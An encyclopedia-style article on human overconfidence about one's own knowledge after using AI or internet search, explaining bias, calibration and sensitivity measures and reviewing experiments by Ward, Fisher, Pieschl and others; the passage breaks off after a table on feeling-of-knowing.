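# Overconfidence in One's Own Knowledge When Relying on AI

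## What does it mean to misjudge one's own knowledge after getting help?

Overconfidence in one's own knowledge when relying on AI means overrating what one knows or can do after getting an answer, a solution or a piece of text from an AI system. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study it. Psychologists first tested the idea on people who look things up on the internet. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers have looked for the same effect in people who study, write and solve problems with AI, and not all of them have found it. Comparing their results requires knowing exactly what people are supposed to be misjudging.

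### Four questions about the same ten problems

Suppose a student works through ten algebra problems with a chatbot and hands in nine correct solutions. A researcher then asks her how many she got right, how much she learned, how many of ten similar problems she would get right without AI, and which ideas in her solutions were her own. The researcher can check what she says. Working without the chatbot, she got four out of ten on a test before the session and gets five on a similar test a week later. According to the chat log, the chatbot came up with the key idea for seven of the problems and she did for the other three.

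The right answers are nine problems, an improvement of one problem, five problems, and three ideas. The nine problems are her joint score, which is what she achieves while using the AI. The improvement of one problem is the amount she learned between the two tests, and her belief about that change is her perceived learning. The five problems are her unaided performance, which is what she achieves without AI or the internet. The question about ideas tests her source memory, which is memory for where something came from rather than memory of the thing itself.

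Now say she answers "nine", "a bit", "eight" and "three". She has her joint score exactly right, is about right on what she learned, and correctly remembers what the chatbot contributed, but she overestimates by three the number of problems she can solve alone. Another student with the same results might distrust the chatbot and guess that only seven of the solutions were correct, and that she could also get seven alone. Seven is two too low for her joint score and two too high for her unaided performance.

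Learning is easy to confuse with unaided performance, but it is a change in that performance rather than its level. A student who could solve nine such problems before using the chatbot, and can still solve nine afterwards, is right to expect nine in an exam but wrong if she thinks the session taught her anything. She can also misremember where her knowledge came from and still judge her ability accurately. For example, she may come to believe that a trick the chatbot showed her was her own, yet have learned it well enough to use it without help.

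The quantities themselves come apart in real classrooms. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites several large field studies of students in which AI help tended to raise results while students had it, for instance in homework, and to lower them in closed-book exams. A student who reads her homework marks as a forecast of her exam could be making a large mistake without being wrong about a single homework mark. The same paper cites an analysis of real conversation logs that credits the AI model with 11–26% of the contributions that shaped the goal of the task, and takes this as a sign that users overestimate their own share. (The percentage alone cannot establish that. One also needs to know what share the users thought they had.)

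Some studies are designed to distinguish what people can do alone from what they can do with help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants work through nine problems with an AI assistant available, then take a six-item final test without it. The researchers compare each person's predicted test score with the actual one, and also record how often the person asked the assistant for the complete answer. Asking only "how well did you do?" after the nine assisted problems would not have shown how well people expected to do alone.

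### Offloading, and judging one's own thinking

Psychologists call what the student did cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid, such as a note, a search engine or an AI system, to reduce the mental work a task demands. Grinschgl and Neubauer (2022), in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, give the everyday examples of following a navigation app and keeping a shopping list on a phone. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) adds using a calculator and asking another person.

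Offloading is not an error in itself. In the experiments that Grinschgl and Neubauer survey, people who offload work faster or make fewer mistakes, and they have capacity left for other tasks. In three experiments by Grinschgl and other colleagues, offloading improved performance on the task at hand but reduced later memory for the offloaded information. When the experimenters forced people to offload and also told them to memorise the material, however, their long-term memory did not suffer. A person can therefore use a tool and still know the material afterwards, so we cannot tell whether a claim to knowledge is inflated just from the fact that the person had help.

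Metacognition is judging and steering one's own thinking, including judging what one knows. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* describes these judgments as imperfect but usable signals about how long a task will take, how hard it feels and whether one is on track. Steering depends on these judgments. People commonly offload more work to an aid when they believe they would do badly without it, though Grinschgl and Neubauer note conflicting results. The student who thinks she could solve eight problems alone has little reason to practise, and she will find out in the exam that she can't solve three of them.

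People may also judge their own performance more accurately than their performance with a tool. The speedup paper hypothesizes that people estimate their own completion times reasonably well but systematically underestimate how long a simple task takes them with AI. If that is right, someone can judge their own abilities fairly well and still misjudge what the tool adds.

### Bias, calibration and sensitivity

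The simplest measure of a misjudgment is the signed error, or bias:

$$\text{bias} = \text{estimate} - \text{measured result}$$

The student expected eight problems and got five, so her bias for unaided performance is +3 problems, or +30 percentage points. A positive bias means overestimation and a negative one means underestimation. *Designing Against Deskilling* subtracts in the opposite order, actual score minus predicted score, so a positive value there means underestimation, and a careless reader could read its results backwards.

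The estimate and the actual score must refer to the same performance. If the researcher subtracts the student's unaided score (five) from her estimate of her joint score (nine), the result of +4 wrongly suggests serious overconfidence, because she estimated her joint score correctly. An average bias can also hide differences between people, as in the Dunning-Kruger pattern, where low scorers overestimate their results more than high scorers do.

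Bias concerns a total, so it doesn't show whether people know *which* of their answers are right. To find that out, researchers ask for a confidence rating on each answer. One important property of these ratings is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the example of predictions held with 80% confidence, which are well calibrated if 80% of them turn out correct. Another important property is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are on average.

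The usual measure of sensitivity is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. To compute it for one person, pair every right answer with every wrong answer and count:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the right answer has more confidence} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

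An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness, and an AUC of 1 means it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. For bell-shaped distributions, Li and Steyvers give the conversion AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of one standard deviation gives an AUC of about 0.76, and two gives about 0.92.

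Two learners, Ana and Ben, each get six of ten questions right. Ana reports 90% confidence in every answer, so her bias is 90 − 60 = +30 points. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. Ana's confidence is tied in every pair, and each tie counts as half, so her AUC is 12/24 = 0.5. Ben reports 70% confidence in each right answer and 40% in each wrong one. His mean confidence is (6 × 70 + 4 × 40)/10 = 58%, so his bias is −2 points. He rates the right answer higher in all 24 pairs, so his AUC is 1.

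The difference matters if each of them has time to recheck four answers. Ben will recheck the four he got wrong. Ana can't tell which of hers are wrong, and if she picks four at random, she will catch an average of 1.6 of her four mistakes.

Ben's calibration is poor, although he does better than Ana on other measures. He is right every time he reports 70% confidence and never right when he reports 40%. This makes him 30 points too cautious on six answers and 40 points too confident on four. These errors nearly cancel in the average, so his bias is small. A common measure of calibration takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level and averages it over all answers. By that measure, Ben (34 points) is slightly worse than Ana (30 points).

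| Six of ten right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Bias | Calibration gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | +30 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 70% | 40% | −2 | 34 | 1 |
| Ana, 30 points lower throughout | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A learner who is almost always certain | 100% | 99% | +39.6 | 39.6 | 1 |

The third row shows Ana's ratings if someone warns her that she is overconfident and she lowers every rating by 30 points. Her bias disappears and her calibration is perfect, since she now reports 60% and is right 60% of the time, but she still has no idea which answers are wrong. Li and Steyvers write that rescaling an AI system's confidence scores can often repair its calibration, whereas improving its sensitivity typically requires changing the system itself. The same arithmetic applies to people, so an intervention can lower average overconfidence without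 helping anyone find their mistakes. The last row adapts an example from Servajean and Servajean, in which confidence is 100% on correct responses and 99% on incorrect ones. Sensitivity is perfect even though overconfidence is very large.

Sensitivity also affects the quality of decisions. Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch noisy three-second animations of coloured dots and name the most frequent colour, with an AI's answer and confidence score shown alongside. People made better final decisions when the AI's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Their model implies that a less accurate AI can be the better assistant if its confidence is more informative. The result concerns the AI's confidence, but a person deciding whether to trust their own answer or look it up faces much the same choice.

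AUC has weaknesses that matter for work with AI. It can only be calculated when there are both right and wrong answers. The algebra student's nine right answers and one wrong answer yield only nine pairs, all involving the same mistake, so her AUC depends heavily on how confident she happened to feel about that one problem. With all ten right, she would have no AUC. Joint scores will have these problems more often when the AI is better.

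AUC also depends on how well people do the task, so a difference in AUC between two groups may only reflect a difference in their task scores. To correct for this in two-choice tasks, psychologists use meta-d′, which Servajean and Servajean define as the task sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual task sensitivity shows how much of the available information they used when rating their confidence, and a ratio of 1 is optimal.

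### The claim in its usual form

Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, state the worry about outside help in three parts. Relying on external systems can inflate what people think they know, it can lead them to credit outside information to their own competence, and it can weaken their metacognitive sensitivity. (A scoping review maps what researchers have written on a subject, without necessarily weighing how good the studies are.)

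In the terms above, inflated knowledge is a positive bias, most naturally in judging unaided performance, and weaker sensitivity is a lower AUC. The part about credit is harder to classify because it covers two mistakes. People may forget that the chatbot supplied an idea, or they may remember this but wrongly believe they could have come up with it themselves. None of the three parts is about the joint score, so a person could have all three problems and still know exactly how good the finished work is.

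The review cites three works for the claim, but judging by its descriptions, none is an experiment on overconfidence. Grinschgl and Neubauer's overview, which also looks to the future, appeared in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT. Its new data, from 467 people, concern the link between personality and trust in AI. It relies on earlier internet experiments as evidence of harm to metacognition. Dunn and colleagues let some participants use the internet to answer general knowledge questions and found them overconfident. Fisher and colleagues concluded that searching online leads people to mistake external information for their own memory. The overview uses these experiments to support the claims about inflated estimates of one's knowledge and misattribution, but it does not discuss weaker sensitivity. Readers would have to look for evidence of that in the original experiments.

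The other two works are more recent and deal with AI directly. Prashant Mahajan's *The Silent Erosion* (2025) is a preprint about cognitive decline across generations. Žnidarič and colleagues elsewhere group it with "conceptual and narrative syntheses". Mahajan's later framework on the same theme, presented in *The Generational Long View of AI*, is likewise explicitly heuristic and makes no predictions. The other work is an article by Duenas and Ruiz (2024) on overreliance on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The review counts it among "position papers".

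So the experimental support that the review presents for the claim consists of studies of internet search. Grinschgl and Neubauer acknowledge that the offloading studies they surveyed used ordinary tablets and computers and that they knew of no research on AI, but they thought the earlier results would carry over. That was a reasonable guess in 2022. But a search engine returns pages that the user still has to read and put together, while a chatbot can provide the finished solution, and it isn't obvious how this difference should affect people's view of themselves. They might feel cleverer because the work went smoothly, or they might notice more easily that they did none of it. In its pages on learning, the review does cite studies in which AI users overestimated their competence, but it does not connect them to the three-part claim.

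The review's design limits what it can show. Žnidarič and colleagues looked only for negative effects and describe their search as deliberately biased toward the upper bound of potential harm, so they would have excluded a study that tested for overconfidence and found none. They did not appraise the quality of individual studies. They also did not extract effect sizes, which makes it hard to interpret their statement that the literature reports "small-to-moderate declines" in metacognitive awareness and judgment accuracy.

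The review also includes few empirical studies of AI. Of its 584 empirical papers, 21 concern AI and 563 concern older technologies such as smartphones and television. The same search found 69 AI papers with no data of their own. At one stage, the reviewers excluded 242 of 329 candidate papers on AI, mainly because their claims of harm had no empirical basis or repeated earlier work. The last search was in August 2025, so the review is missing more than a year of newer experiments.

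Most of the 21 empirical papers are cross-sectional, meaning they compare people at a single point in time, and only two include any component that lasted for weeks. The papers also rely overwhelmingly on self-reports. This weakness is tolerable for many questions but close to disqualifying for overestimation, because bias is an estimate minus a result and a self-report supplies only the estimate. Students who say in a survey that ChatGPT has made them better at statistics may be right or wrong, and we can't tell which without a statistics test.

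## Does searching the internet make people think they know more?

In most experiments, people who have just looked something up rate their own knowledge higher than people who have not. Judging whether the higher rating is a mistake requires knowing what they were rating and measuring what they actually knew. The claim that searching makes people think they know more is known mainly through two sets of experiments. Other researchers have since tried similar designs and confirmed only some of the results.

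### Rating oneself on topics one never looked up

In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments that followed the same plan. In the first phase, participants considered questions that call for an explanation, such as how a zipper works. One group looked up the answers online, and the experimenters told the other group not to. In the second phase, nobody searched, and everyone rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics, such as how tornadoes form or why Swiss cheese has holes. The people who had searched in the first phase rated themselves higher than those who had not.

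To test whether the searchers had simply read more or spent longer on the task, the researchers gave the other group the same explanations to read and matched the time. The searchers still rated themselves higher. In another experiment, the two groups' ratings did not differ before the first phase. Searching did not change people's ratings on questions about their own past, which a search engine can't answer.

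According to PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015), a summary by the American Psychological Association, people who searched the internet had an inflated view of their own knowledge even when they didn't find a full answer. This effect disappeared when the experimenters gave people a link to a particular page, so that they used the internet without searching it.

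People who have just been searching might take "how well could you answer this?" to mean "how well could you answer this with your phone?", in which case a higher rating would be reasonable. Fisher and colleagues therefore specified in one experiment that people would have no outside sources, and the searchers still rated themselves higher. In another, they showed participants brain scans with different amounts of activity and asked which would look most like their own brain while they answered. The searchers picked more active brains. Both results suggest that people were thinking of knowledge in their heads, not information they could look up.

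However, none of the participants had to explain how tornadoes form. Mattes and Pieschl point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (2022) that without a measure of performance, the experiments could not show that anyone overestimated their ability. The experiments showed only that searching raised people's ratings. If people who have not searched underestimate what they can explain, the searchers' ratings might have been more accurate.

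### Predicting a test without Google

Adrian Ward's experiments come closer to measuring a mistake. His doctoral dissertation, *One with the Cloud* (Ward, 2013), bases them on the theory of transactive memory, which holds that people who spend a lot of time together divide up what they need to remember and keep track of who knows what. In an early test of the theory, dating couples remembered more of a list than newly formed pairs did, and the two partners remembered mostly different items.

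Ward suggests that people treat the internet as a partner of this kind, but one that is unusually easy to overlook because Google answers in a fraction of a second. When you ask a friend a question, you have to find her and wait while she thinks, so it stays obvious that you are using her knowledge.

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people in total. Six of the designs have a counterpart in the dissertation, so the two works are better treated as one body of evidence than as a finding and its replication.

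In the first experiment, people answered ten general knowledge questions either on their own or with Google, and then agreed or disagreed with statements about their own mental abilities. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, quotes some of these statements, such as "I am smart" and "I have a better memory than most people". Another was about knowing where to look up an answer one doesn't have. The Google group got more questions right, and rated both their ability to find information and their own memory higher than the other group did.

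It's hard to call such a rating wrong, because some people do have a better memory than most. In the second experiment of *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022), participants therefore predicted how many questions they would get right on a second test without Google. Those who had used Google on the first test predicted higher scores. Only half of the participants had rated themselves beforehand, which helps rule out the possibility that the ratings had influenced the predictions.

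In the third experiment, people actually took the second test, after Ward had shown both groups the correct answers to the first. The Google group again predicted higher scores than the other group did, but performed no better. This is the most direct evidence in the series because the predictions and the results both concern unaided performance.

In this comparison, using Google raised people's predictions relative to their results. How far off each group was also depends on its average prediction and score. Suppose both groups get five out of ten on the second test. If the Google group predicted seven and the other group five, Google made people overconfident. If they predicted five and four, the Google group was exactly right and the other group was too pessimistic. Ward interprets the actual result as a sign that people may become overconfident when they fail to appreciate the internet's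 contribution.

The second possibility is realistic in at least some settings. *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments* (Flanagin and Lew, 2022) found that the least competent participants overestimated how well they did compared with others, while the most competent underestimated it. Access to online information eliminated the underestimation among the most competent, making their estimates higher and more accurate.

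Ward's fourth experiment compared people who answered questions using Google with people who answered without it. Some of those without Google were told that they had got eight out of ten right, whatever their real score, and were then asked whether they agreed. Google users were about as confident in their memory as the people who believed the false score, while people who had neither Google nor feedback resembled those who didn't believe it. Google users seem to have treated their good result as their own achievement. But participants were not randomly assigned to believe or disbelieve the score, and people who already trust their memory are probably more willing to believe it, so the match with the Google group is suggestive at best.

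### What weakened the effect

In the fifth experiment, some people had to write down their own answer before they consulted Google. They rated their cognitive abilities lower, and expected to do worse on a future test, than people who googled without writing an answer first. In the sixth, Ward slowed Google down so that results took 25 seconds to appear. People who used the slow version were no more confident than people without Google, and did not predict better scores than them on a later test.

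Ward thinks ordinary search hides how little people knew beforehand. The next section covers possible mechanisms, including fluency, the ease of finding or understanding information. The fifth experiment also has a simple explanation. A person who writes down ten answers and then looks them up learns how many she got wrong. If she got six wrong, she has good reason to predict a low score next time, whether or not she would otherwise have confused Google's knowledge with her own.

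In the seventh experiment, the effect of using Google also depended on how difficult the questions were. With questions of medium difficulty, Google users thought they were smarter and had better memories, and they expected to know more in future. With easy questions, using Google made no difference to these judgments. With hard ones, it raised people's expectations for similarly hard questions. A plausible explanation is that people gain little from Google on easy questions because they already know most of the answers, while on questions of medium difficulty they can more easily believe they would have known the answers without it.

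Flanagin and Lew tested the effect of answering first in a separate experiment with 178 people in the United States. Participants were given 15 trivia questions and a search engine. One group searched immediately, a second had to think for six seconds before searching, and a third had to answer all the questions from memory and then look them up. Afterwards, everyone estimated what percentage they would get right on a similar quiz without a search engine. The average estimate across the three groups was 69%.

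The group that answered before searching predicted lower quiz scores and rated their thinking ability lower, which agrees with Ward. Contrary to Ward, their memory ratings did not differ from the other groups'. People who thought for six seconds before searching made similar predictions to those who searched right away. Perhaps six seconds is too short, or perhaps people easily revise a guess they haven't written down once they see the right answer. All three groups used the web, so this experiment can't show that searching raises confidence in the first place, and none of the participants took the quiz whose scores they predicted.

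### Forgetting that one looked something up

Ward's eighth experiment measured source memory, not confidence. People answered 50 general knowledge questions from their own knowledge, with Google, or with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia group got a direct link to the relevant page for each question. Later, everyone saw the original 50 questions mixed with 20 new ones. According to *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an article from Ward's business school, Texas McCombs, they had to say whether they had answered each question from their own knowledge, answered it with the internet, or not seen it before.

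The Google users were less accurate about the source than the Wikipedia users, and more likely to say that an answer they had found online had come from their own memory. "People even forget that they Googled a question," Ward says. The new questions give an idea of how much people are guessing, because they show how often someone claims to have known the answer to a question that never came up.

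This result comes from comparing two ways of using the internet that differ in several respects. Google users typed a query and saw a short answer, while Wikipedia users followed a link and had to find the answer in an article. Ward thinks the surrounding text reminded people that the knowledge came from elsewhere. It might also have mattered that Wikipedia users didn't search, as it did when Fisher and colleagues gave people a link.

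People can misremember where they got an answer and still predict their next score correctly, because they may well have learned the answer when they looked it up.

### Which results held up

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the basic finding of Fisher and colleagues across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages did not account for the difference. In the last experiment, some people did not search but saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched, so the act of searching was not necessary for the effect. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with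 nine experiments on explanations, translations and word searches, likewise concludes that the effect of searching on people's judgments depends on the cues available while they search.

Stephanie Pieschl (2021) had already added the missing measure of performance. Her 184 participants went through two phases with unrelated questions, and a random half had internet access in each phase. In the second phase, they also wrote answers, which Pieschl scored. People with internet access gave better answers, but they also overestimated their ability and performance more, both before and after answering. The judgments made after answering were more accurate.

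The carry-over that made the earlier experiments striking did not appear. Having had the internet in the first phase made no difference to people's judgments in the second. This is the closest check on whether searching for one thing makes people overconfident about another, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 92 people on each side of the comparison, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and less for anything smaller.

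Mattes and Pieschl then repeated the part that had worked, using 166 participants and preregistering (recording in advance) their hypotheses and analyses. Each participant spent up to 15 minutes explaining something, such as how the heart pumps blood, once with the internet and once without. They had to use their own words, and they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were of giving a good answer. Two raters who did not know which condition each answer came from scored the answers from 0 to 7. The table gives the average bias in points.

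| | Bias with the internet | Bias without it | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| After answering | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The difference goes in the expected direction but is much smaller than the 0.55 standard deviations Mattes and Pieschl cite from Pieschl's original experiment. It is also statistically fragile. The reported p-values of .031 and .035 fit a one-sided test, which only counts differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .06 and .07, just above the usual .05 threshold. Mattes and Pieschl also disclose that they departed from their preregistered analysis for this comparison because the spread of scores differed between the two conditions.

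Participants may have overestimated their answers partly because their standards differed from the raters'. After the first two questions, the researchers showed participants the raters' scoring guide and had them answer two more. The average bias dropped, and people were quite accurate about the answers they wrote with the internet. This suggests that some of them had rated their explanations too highly mainly because they used a more lenient standard. But lenient standards should inflate ratings with or without the internet, and the experiment found no clear sign that the guide reduced the bias more in one condition than in the other. Lenient standards therefore don't explain why the internet made a difference.

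In *Distributed metacognition* (Dunn, Gaspar, McLean and colleagues, 2021), 194 people answered general knowledge questions from memory alone and with the help of the internet. They were randomly assigned to judge their accuracy either before or after answering. People were more overconfident with the internet than without it, and more overconfident when they judged their accuracy afterwards than beforehand. Those who were more overconfident about their memory also tended to be more overconfident when using the internet, so some of the bias seems to come from the person rather than the tool.

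Their confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right when they used the internet, especially when they gave their judgments in advance. That may be because a person can check whether a name feels familiar, but this tells her little about whether she will find the right page. Better scores with the internet might also account for part of the drop, since sensitivity measures can shift with performance. The result supports the third part of the claim, about sensitivity, but only for judgments of work done with the internet. It doesn't show whether people become worse at judging their own memory after using the internet.

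Mattes and Pieschl call the findings of Fisher, Pieschl and Dunn "remarkably consistent". The findings point in the same direction, but they are about different things. Fisher's participants rated what they could explain on their own, while Pieschl and Dunn found that people overestimated their joint scores with the internet. Ward's third experiment is still the best evidence that people overestimate their unaided performance.

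In a 2011 experiment, people were slower to name the colour in which words like "Google" were printed after they had faced difficult trivia questions, which suggested that the questions had made them think of the internet. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, a well-known later replication, found no conclusive evidence of this effect. It casts doubt on the idea that hard questions automatically bring computers to mind, but people could still overrate their knowledge after a search even if that idea is false.

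### Is the internet part of what a person knows?

Some philosophers would object that these experiments assume too narrow a view of knowledge. In their 1998 argument for the extended mind thesis, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything important in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he knew where the museum was even before he looked.

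*Extended Cognition and the Internet* considers what follows if online information works like Otto's notebook. People would then gain what the philosopher David Ludwig calls "an explosion of dispositional beliefs and knowledge" from resources such as Wikipedia and Google. Dispositional beliefs are beliefs that a person holds without currently thinking about them. On this view, someone who rates her knowledge higher after a search may just have been reminded of how much she knows.

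The analogy with Otto's notebook may not extend to the internet. Otto wrote his notebook entries himself and had accepted each as true, whereas most people have never seen the web pages that explain how tornadoes form. Clark and Chalmers mention earlier acceptance as a feature of Otto's case, though they are unsure whether it is essential. The people in the control groups also own phones, so they should have the same extended knowledge as the searchers. A defender of the thesis can reply that the control groups underrated themselves because nothing had reminded them of that knowledge. This reply is hard to refute without a measure of performance.

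A related idea is that knowledge belongs to communities. *Too humble for words* summarises experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which people rated their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher when they heard that experts understood it. It also describes research in which people rated their ability to answer questions *without* the internet higher when the internet was available to them. The first result looks fairly reasonable if most of what we call knowing is being connected to people who know. The second is harder to defend, because the question explicitly excluded that connection. *Too humble for words* describes people as confusing what the community knows with what they know on their own.

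The best reply to both objections is that people can be plainly wrong about how they will do on a test without access to outside information. Even if Otto knows the address as long as he has his notebook, he is wrong if he expects to recite it after leaving the notebook at home. Someone who expects to answer seven questions correctly without Google and gets five right is also wrong. However, this reply doesn't cover every finding.

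| What people judged | Evidence | Does the objection still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| How smart they are and how good their memory is | Ward | Yes. The statements don't say whether the internet counts. |
| How well they could explain unrelated topics without outside sources | Fisher and colleagues | No, but nobody tested whether the ratings were too high. |
| Their score on a later test without the internet | Ward, third experiment | No. The test excluded the internet, and the Google group did no better on it. |
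| The quality of answers written with the internet | Mattes and Pieschl; Dunn and colleagues | No. The internet was available, and people still overestimated the result. |
| Whether they had looked an answer up | Ward, eighth experiment | No. This is a question about a past event. |

The finding in the fourth row holds whether or not the reply is right. Even if a person and her search engine form a single knower, that knower overestimated its answers in these experiments. In the last row, people could choose "the internet" as the source, so even a broad notion of memory doesn't make "my own knowledge" the right answer for something they had just googled.

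The self-ratings in the first row are the easiest to defend. Someone who agrees that she has a good memory after using Google might be wrong about her unaided memory, or she might be describing how well she can answer questions in daily life, where she nearly always has a phone. A researcher would have to ask how well she expects to do without the phone to tell which it is.

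## Why can outside help feel like one's own knowledge?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people rate their own knowledge higher after a search. More than one may be true, and most predict the basic result equally well. The most useful experiments therefore change one possible cause while holding the others constant, which is difficult.

### Shared memory with an unnoticed partner

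Adrian Ward's explanation for his Google experiments builds on transactive memory, the way people who know each other well share the work of remembering. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) compare a couple to two computers with separate memories, each keeping a directory of what the other stores. Each partner has a general idea of what the other knows in detail.

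Researchers tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people stayed with their partners, while others worked with a stranger from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences on topics such as history, food and television, and each person later wrote down what they remembered. Real couples recalled an average of 31.4 items between them, compared with 27.6 for strangers, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When the researchers told each person which topics to remember, strangers recalled 30.1 items and real couples only 23.8, presumably because the instructions clashed with how the couples already divided up remembering.

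The real couples also agreed on who knew more about most of the topics. So sharing memory doesn't in itself make people confuse a partner's knowledge with their own, and it works best when they can tell the two apart. To explain overconfidence, Ward has to add that people overlook the internet's part because it answers so quickly. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access to Search*, point out that the partnership with the internet is also one-sided. Unlike Google, a spouse sometimes asks you for the information you are supposed to remember, and you may discover that you have forgotten it.

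In one study, 164 students rated their cognitive abilities higher when they had access to search tools. The increase can't be entirely a mistake, because part of the scale concerns the ability to find information, which a search engine does improve. Students who began with low ratings changed the most, but some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who happen to rate themselves unusually low once tend to rate themselves higher the next time.

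If relying on a partner often makes people lose track of the boundary between their own knowledge and the partner's, the effect should be strongest with a familiar tool. In an experiment by Hamilton and Yao that Flanagin and Lew describe, people who searched on their own phones or laptops rated their cognitive abilities higher than people who used the laboratory's devices. Hamilton and Yao suggest that a familiar device blurs the line between internal and external knowledge, while Flanagin and Lew suggest that it just makes searching easier.

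### Ease mistaken for knowledge

When a fact comes to mind quickly, we usually know it well, so it makes sense to treat ease, or fluency, as a sign of knowledge. A quick search produces a similar feeling of ease, and people may credit that ease to themselves instead of the search engine. If this explanation is right, confidence should rise and fall with ease, whatever its source, and an awkward search should make people less confident.

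Search features such as Google's Featured Snippets, boxes that show an answer above the search results, make answers quicker and easier to find. In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi (2023) report an experiment in which people answered questions. Easier retrieval made them more confident about the knowledge in their own heads.

Fluency would also explain why, in Eliseev and Marsh's last experiment, seeing a list of search results raised confidence as much as searching did. Eliseev and Marsh think the previews made the explanations feel familiar. They compare this to the psychologist Edward Titchener's example of someone who glances across a street, gets distracted, and then feels while crossing that they have crossed it before. The shared-memory account explains this result less well, because the participants who were shown the list never searched the internet.

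The idea that consulting the internet is enough to make people count its contents as their own knowledge also fits poorly with results from Eliseev's dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*. If it were enough, looking up translations should have raised people's confidence in their knowledge. Instead, in the dissertation's experiments on translations and word searches, searching felt difficult and reduced their confidence.

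Other evidence fits the fluency explanation less well. In Flanagin and Lew's own experiment, a check confirmed that searching immediately, thinking first and answering first differed in how fluent they felt. If confidence simply followed fluency, people who thought first should have predicted scores between those of the other two groups, but they predicted about the same scores as people who searched immediately. Flanagin and Lew acknowledge that this is somewhat inconsistent with fluency explanations.

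In a study by Stone and Storm, people who found answers faster predicted higher scores on a later test of the same material. Finding answers quickly may have given them false confidence, but people probably also search faster on subjects they already know something about.

### Not finding out what one doesn't know

Someone who tries to remember the capital of Kazakhstan and can't learns that she doesn't know it well enough to recall it. If the answer appears before she tries, she can go on believing that she would have remembered it. According to this explanation, people mistake outside help for their own knowledge when they haven't attempted the task and noticed that they failed. A smooth search matters only because it gives them the answer before this can happen.

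In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) ran eight experiments with 2,440 participants on a wide range of tasks, including general knowledge. Participants judged their own performance more accurately when outside help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it.

The result for delays doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because waiting gives people time to discover that they don't know the answer but also makes getting the answer less fluent. The same is true of Ward's finding that slowing Google down removed the increase in confidence. The result for active choice is more informative. Help that arrives at the press of a button can be just as quick and easy to use as help that appears unasked, but a person who presses the button has noticed that she wants help. She may also find it easier to remember later that she asked.

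One way to separate the two explanations would be to delay the answer while keeping people busy with another task, such as counting backwards, so that they can't search their memory. Their confidence should still fall if fluency matters, but stay high if failing to remember is what matters. The opposite experiment would let people try and fail to remember the answer, then give them a fast, easy search.

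Lew and Flanagin (2024), in *The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment*, ran an experiment similar to this second one, though for another reason. They were interested in the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows something one can't currently recall. Ward had suggested that searching raises confidence by confirming this feeling. A person thinks "I know this", sees the answer on Google, and concludes that she knew it all along. But nobody had measured the feeling in these experiments.

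In their first study, 249 people answered trivia questions from memory until there were five they couldn't answer, and rated how strongly they felt they knew those five answers. The researchers then randomly assigned them to search for the answers, to receive the answers without searching, or to go straight to the final questionnaire. They included the second group because hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one knew before learning the answer, could raise people's confidence without any searching.

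The three groups gave similar ratings of their thinking, memory and ability to find information. People had a stronger feeling of knowing for questions of medium difficulty than for hard ones. Searchers who had a stronger feeling of knowing also rated their ability to find information higher, but not their thinking or memory.

The second study, with 268 people, measured the feeling of knowing separately for each question. Lew and Flanagin then compared people whose feelings were mostly strong with people whose feelings were mostly weak.

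| | Strong feeling of knowing | Weak feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of own memory (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.27 |
| Perceived difficulty of the questions (1 to 5) | 2.86 | 3.40 |
| Predicted score on a similar quiz without a search engine | 72% | 52% |

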